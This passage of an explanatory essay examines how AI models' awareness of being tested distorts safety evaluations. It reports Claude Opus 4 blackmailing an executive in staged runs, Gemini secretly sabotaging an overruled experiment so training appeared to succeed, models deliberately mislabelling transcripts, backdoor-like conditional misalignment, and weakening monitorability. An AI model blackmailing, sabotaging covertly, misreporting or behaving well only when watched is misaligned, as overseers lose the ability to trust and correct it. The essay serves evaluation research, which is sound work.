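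Anthropic also ran a version in which Claude Opus 4 first had to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that the scenario was a test. This difference does not by itself show that Claude restrained itself because it believed it was in a test, or that the 55.1% is closer to what it would do in a real company.

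The split doesn't show this, because Anthropic didn't decide which runs would contain which belief. Something else may have influenced both the belief and the behaviour. Suppose that Claude happens to reason carefully in half of the runs and hastily in the other half, with these invented rates:

| Kind of run | States that it is a test | Blackmails the executive |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 95% | 4% |
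| Hasty | 5% | 58% |

Suppose also that, within each kind of run, what Claude states about the test makes no difference to what it does. Nearly all the runs where it states that the scenario is real are then hasty ones, and it blackmails the executive in 55% of them, compared with 7% of the runs where it states that the scenario is a test. These figures almost match Anthropic's, but convincing this imaginary Claude that the scenario was real would not change how often it blackmailed anyone.

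A model may also be inclined to refuse first and only then mention that the scenario looks artificial. A model's written reasoning may also not reflect what drives its behaviour.

The forecast depends on which explanation is right. If the belief causes the restraint, models look safer in tests they recognise than they really are. If careful reasoning causes both the belief and the restraint, the model will also reason carefully in some real situations, so the overall rate is a better guide than the 55.1%.

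### Changing one thing at a time

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures because Anthropic had reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. In one scenario, an AI agent helps run experiments at an AI company and has objected to one that would remove a model's ability to say that it withdraws consent. The project leader has overruled the objection. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs. In 11 of these it did so secretly, for example by swapping a file for one full of zeros so that the training appeared to succeed. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly in 1 of 20 runs, and the other ten models never interfered secretly in 200 runs.

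In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini stated that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs (58%) and in four of the other eight (50%). If anything, suspicion went with slightly worse behaviour, the opposite of the blackmail experiment. But with so few runs, a 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −36 to +53 percentage points, and Lynch and colleagues rightly call this weak evidence either way. They also deliberately searched for scenarios that produce failures, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use.

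Another of their experiments gives better evidence of a cause. Several models had to label whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 had followed an instruction in each of 18 transcripts. It had refused on ethical grounds in all of them, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". When the prompt stated that developers would use the non-compliant transcripts to discourage such behaviour in future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 calls. When the prompt stated instead that developers would discourage the behaviour in *compliant* transcripts, the rate fell to 3.3%. Claude Mythos Preview's rate fell from 85.6% to 16.7%, and was 27.8% when the prompt didn't mention a consequence.

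The transcripts and the correct label stayed the same, so the sentence about consequences must explain these differences. The researchers decided who got which sentence, but they did not choose the runs in which Claude would suspect a test.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), at OpenAI, took the same approach to test awareness in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They studied agents that meet a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose shifted its success rate substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was incorrect.

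These tests made the models look worse than they were, which complicates the usual worry that models behave well only while someone is testing them. An agent might, for example, ignore a warning because it wrongly assumes the test is about finishing the task. Telling the agents about the evaluation may have had little effect because many already suspected one, so the result doesn't show that awareness never matters.

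### A low rate from a suspicious model

Even a low failure rate is hard to interpret if the model often suspects a test. Suppose a model considers the possibility of a test in 95% of scenarios and breaks a rule in 3% of all scenarios. In the 5% of scenarios where it didn't consider a test, it could have broken a rule anywhere from 0% to 60% of the time, since 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. In the other 95%, it considered that it might be in a test but didn't necessarily conclude that it was.

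Evaluators may also fail to notice that a model suspects it is being tested. A common way to oversee an AI agent is to have another agent review its actions and read its reasoning. But the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports signs from tests of unreleased models that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, an explainer from a policy think tank, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed that it was aware of being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions. If both figures applied to the same runs, the model would have recognised the test in about four fifths of the runs where it didn't mention one. Comparing runs where it voiced suspicion with runs where it didn't would then mostly compare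 aware runs with other aware runs.

Researchers can look inside a model for unspoken recognition that it is being tested. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell test prompts from ordinary ones in Llama-3.3-70B, which is now an old model. On four sets of prompts for testing deception, the probe classified 37%, 81%, 94% and 100% as test-like. The lowest figure came from short prompts that describe fairly realistic situations. The probe was far from perfect, and it also classified some real users' maths questions as test-like. The result shows only that the model's activity contains the distinction, not whether the model acts on it.

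### Safe until the question mentions fishing

A model can also pass a test without recognising that it is being tested, if the test leaves out the contexts in which the model misbehaves. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods, such as mixing in harmless examples, for preventing the emergent misalignment that can follow training on a narrow bad behaviour. The resulting models usually did well on standard questions but gave misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the bad part of their training data.

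In one experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a *fishing* trip. It also gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and never when the question left out the industry.

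Most of their other experiments used programming examples in which the assistant writes insecure code without warning the user. The test questions had nothing to do with programming, but in one condition the prompt asked the model to format its answer as Python code.

| Training | Misaligned answers to standard prompts | Misaligned answers to prompts resembling the training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chats | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
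| GPT-4.1: the same mixture | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o: insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | About a tenth of the rate with the coding prompt | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1: insecure code that users request for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% |

In the last row, the test prompt presented the question as part of preparing a class. GPT-4o reached only 0.3% with the same training and the same kind of prompt, so the effect differs between models. The 0.41% is less certain than the rates above it. Dubiński and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of eight questions from each of three trained copies of the model, so 0.41% is about ten answers out of 2,400. Still, training on harmless chats after the bad examples worked much better than mixing the two.

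The overall rate with the coding prompt rose as the share of insecure code grew, but on some questions the rate peaked at a medium share and then fell.

They also tested inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem expected, so that the model won't behave that way when the instruction is missing. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, always in an unusual format. Without inoculation, it gave its name as Hitler in 31% of replies in that format. After training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most copies of the model rarely or never did. But when the researchers put the instruction back, the rate was close to 100%. Telling the model *never* to adopt unexpected characters also led it to give the name in a substantial share of replies, presumably because the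 two instructions share so many words.

These were small, artificial experiments on models that newer ones have replaced. But companies train models on mixtures in which a few bad examples could go unnoticed. The mixture may not be necessary, since *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* describes similar behaviour in three families of open models trained only on harmful examples that each contained a trigger.

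The effect on users depends on how often the triggering context occurs. If one request in 20 resembled the coding prompt, the GPT-4o model in the first row would give misaligned answers to between 1.1% and 1.5% of all requests, although its rate on the standard questions is below 0.4%. A company whose customers all work with code would see a rate closer to 22%.

### How far the comparison with masks and finks goes

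A model that behaves well because it recognises a test is like a fragile glass in protective packing. The test doesn't change the model's weights, so the model may still tend to misbehave. Recognition is therefore more like a mask, which stops a tendency from showing, than a fink, which would have to change the model itself. Blandfort and Pawar's training of four models on records of their own behaviour came closer to a fink. It improved some of the models' self-predictions but also changed their behaviour, so the models were partly describing how they used to behave.

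A test can also act as a mimic, which means it produces a behaviour that the model has no general tendency towards. For example, an email account that contains both a planned shutdown and evidence of an affair looks like the start of a thriller, and a model might blackmail someone because it is continuing the story.

The comparison with the glass fails for three reasons. We can see the packing, remove it and drop the glass again, but testers can't see a model's suspicion directly or reliably remove it. Recognising a test is also something the model itself does, while the packing is separate from the glass. Finally, the model's weights produce good behaviour in one context and bad behaviour in another, and we have no reason to call only one of these its real disposition. It is more accurate to treat the apparent realism of the situation as another feature of the context, like the number of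 digits in a sum, and to ask how the response rate changes with it.

The third difference is that we can leave packed glasses out when we define fragility, because everyone can tell which glasses are packed. Real requests, however, sometimes look like tests, and the probe misclassified the users' maths questions in this way. A model that behaves worse when it classifies a request as a test will therefore sometimes behave worse with real customers, so a criterion for real use has to cover the real requests that the model misclassifies.

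We can explain conditional misalignment without a mask or a fink. Nothing interferes when a model answers a standard question, and the answer is good evidence about questions of that kind. The model is more like the concrete block that breaks only when it lands on one corner. A tester who never drops it on that corner will get accurate results that don't generalise to every drop.

### Measuring and reporting the difference

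Evaluators can vary the realism of a test. They could present the same decision as a questionnaire item, a short simulated task and a long task built from real files and messages, then compare the failure rates. If the rate is 5% in all three, a rate of about 5% in use is more plausible. If it rises with realism, from 1% to 4% to 12%, even the most realistic version may give too low a figure. OpenAI's deployment simulation is one way to get realistic material. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines it with fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing.

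Evaluators can also try to directly change a model's belief about whether it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI systems for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals to deal with test awareness, whether or not the model expresses it. With such access, they can steer a model by altering its internal activity as it runs, for example to suppress its recognition of a test. Evaluators used steering on Claude Mythos Preview. Steering at least lets evaluators choose which runs receive the change, although it may alter more than the intended belief.

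Evaluators should report the failure rate separately for runs where the model says it may be in a test and runs where it doesn't, along with the number of runs of each kind. Suppose a model complies with all 1,000 staged shutdown requests but mentions a possible test in 960 of them. By the 3/n formula, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.3% for the whole test but 7.5% for the 40 runs where it didn't mention a test. Even those 40 aren't a sample of real use, since the model may have recognised the test without saying so.

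A report on conditional misalignment should give the rate of misaligned behaviour on standard prompts and the rate on prompts that resemble the training data. Developers can search that data for unusual formats, topics and instructions, and include these in the test questions. An outside evaluator who can't see the data has to guess at the triggers, and could easily miss one such as fishing.

Testers should then claim only what their test showed. A tester who has used only a questionnaire can report that the model said it would shut down. After the 1,000 staged requests, the tester can add that the model did shut down each time, in a simulation it usually suspected was a test. To claim that the model would shut down in real use, the tester needs evidence that the result did not depend on that suspicion or on the choice of contexts.
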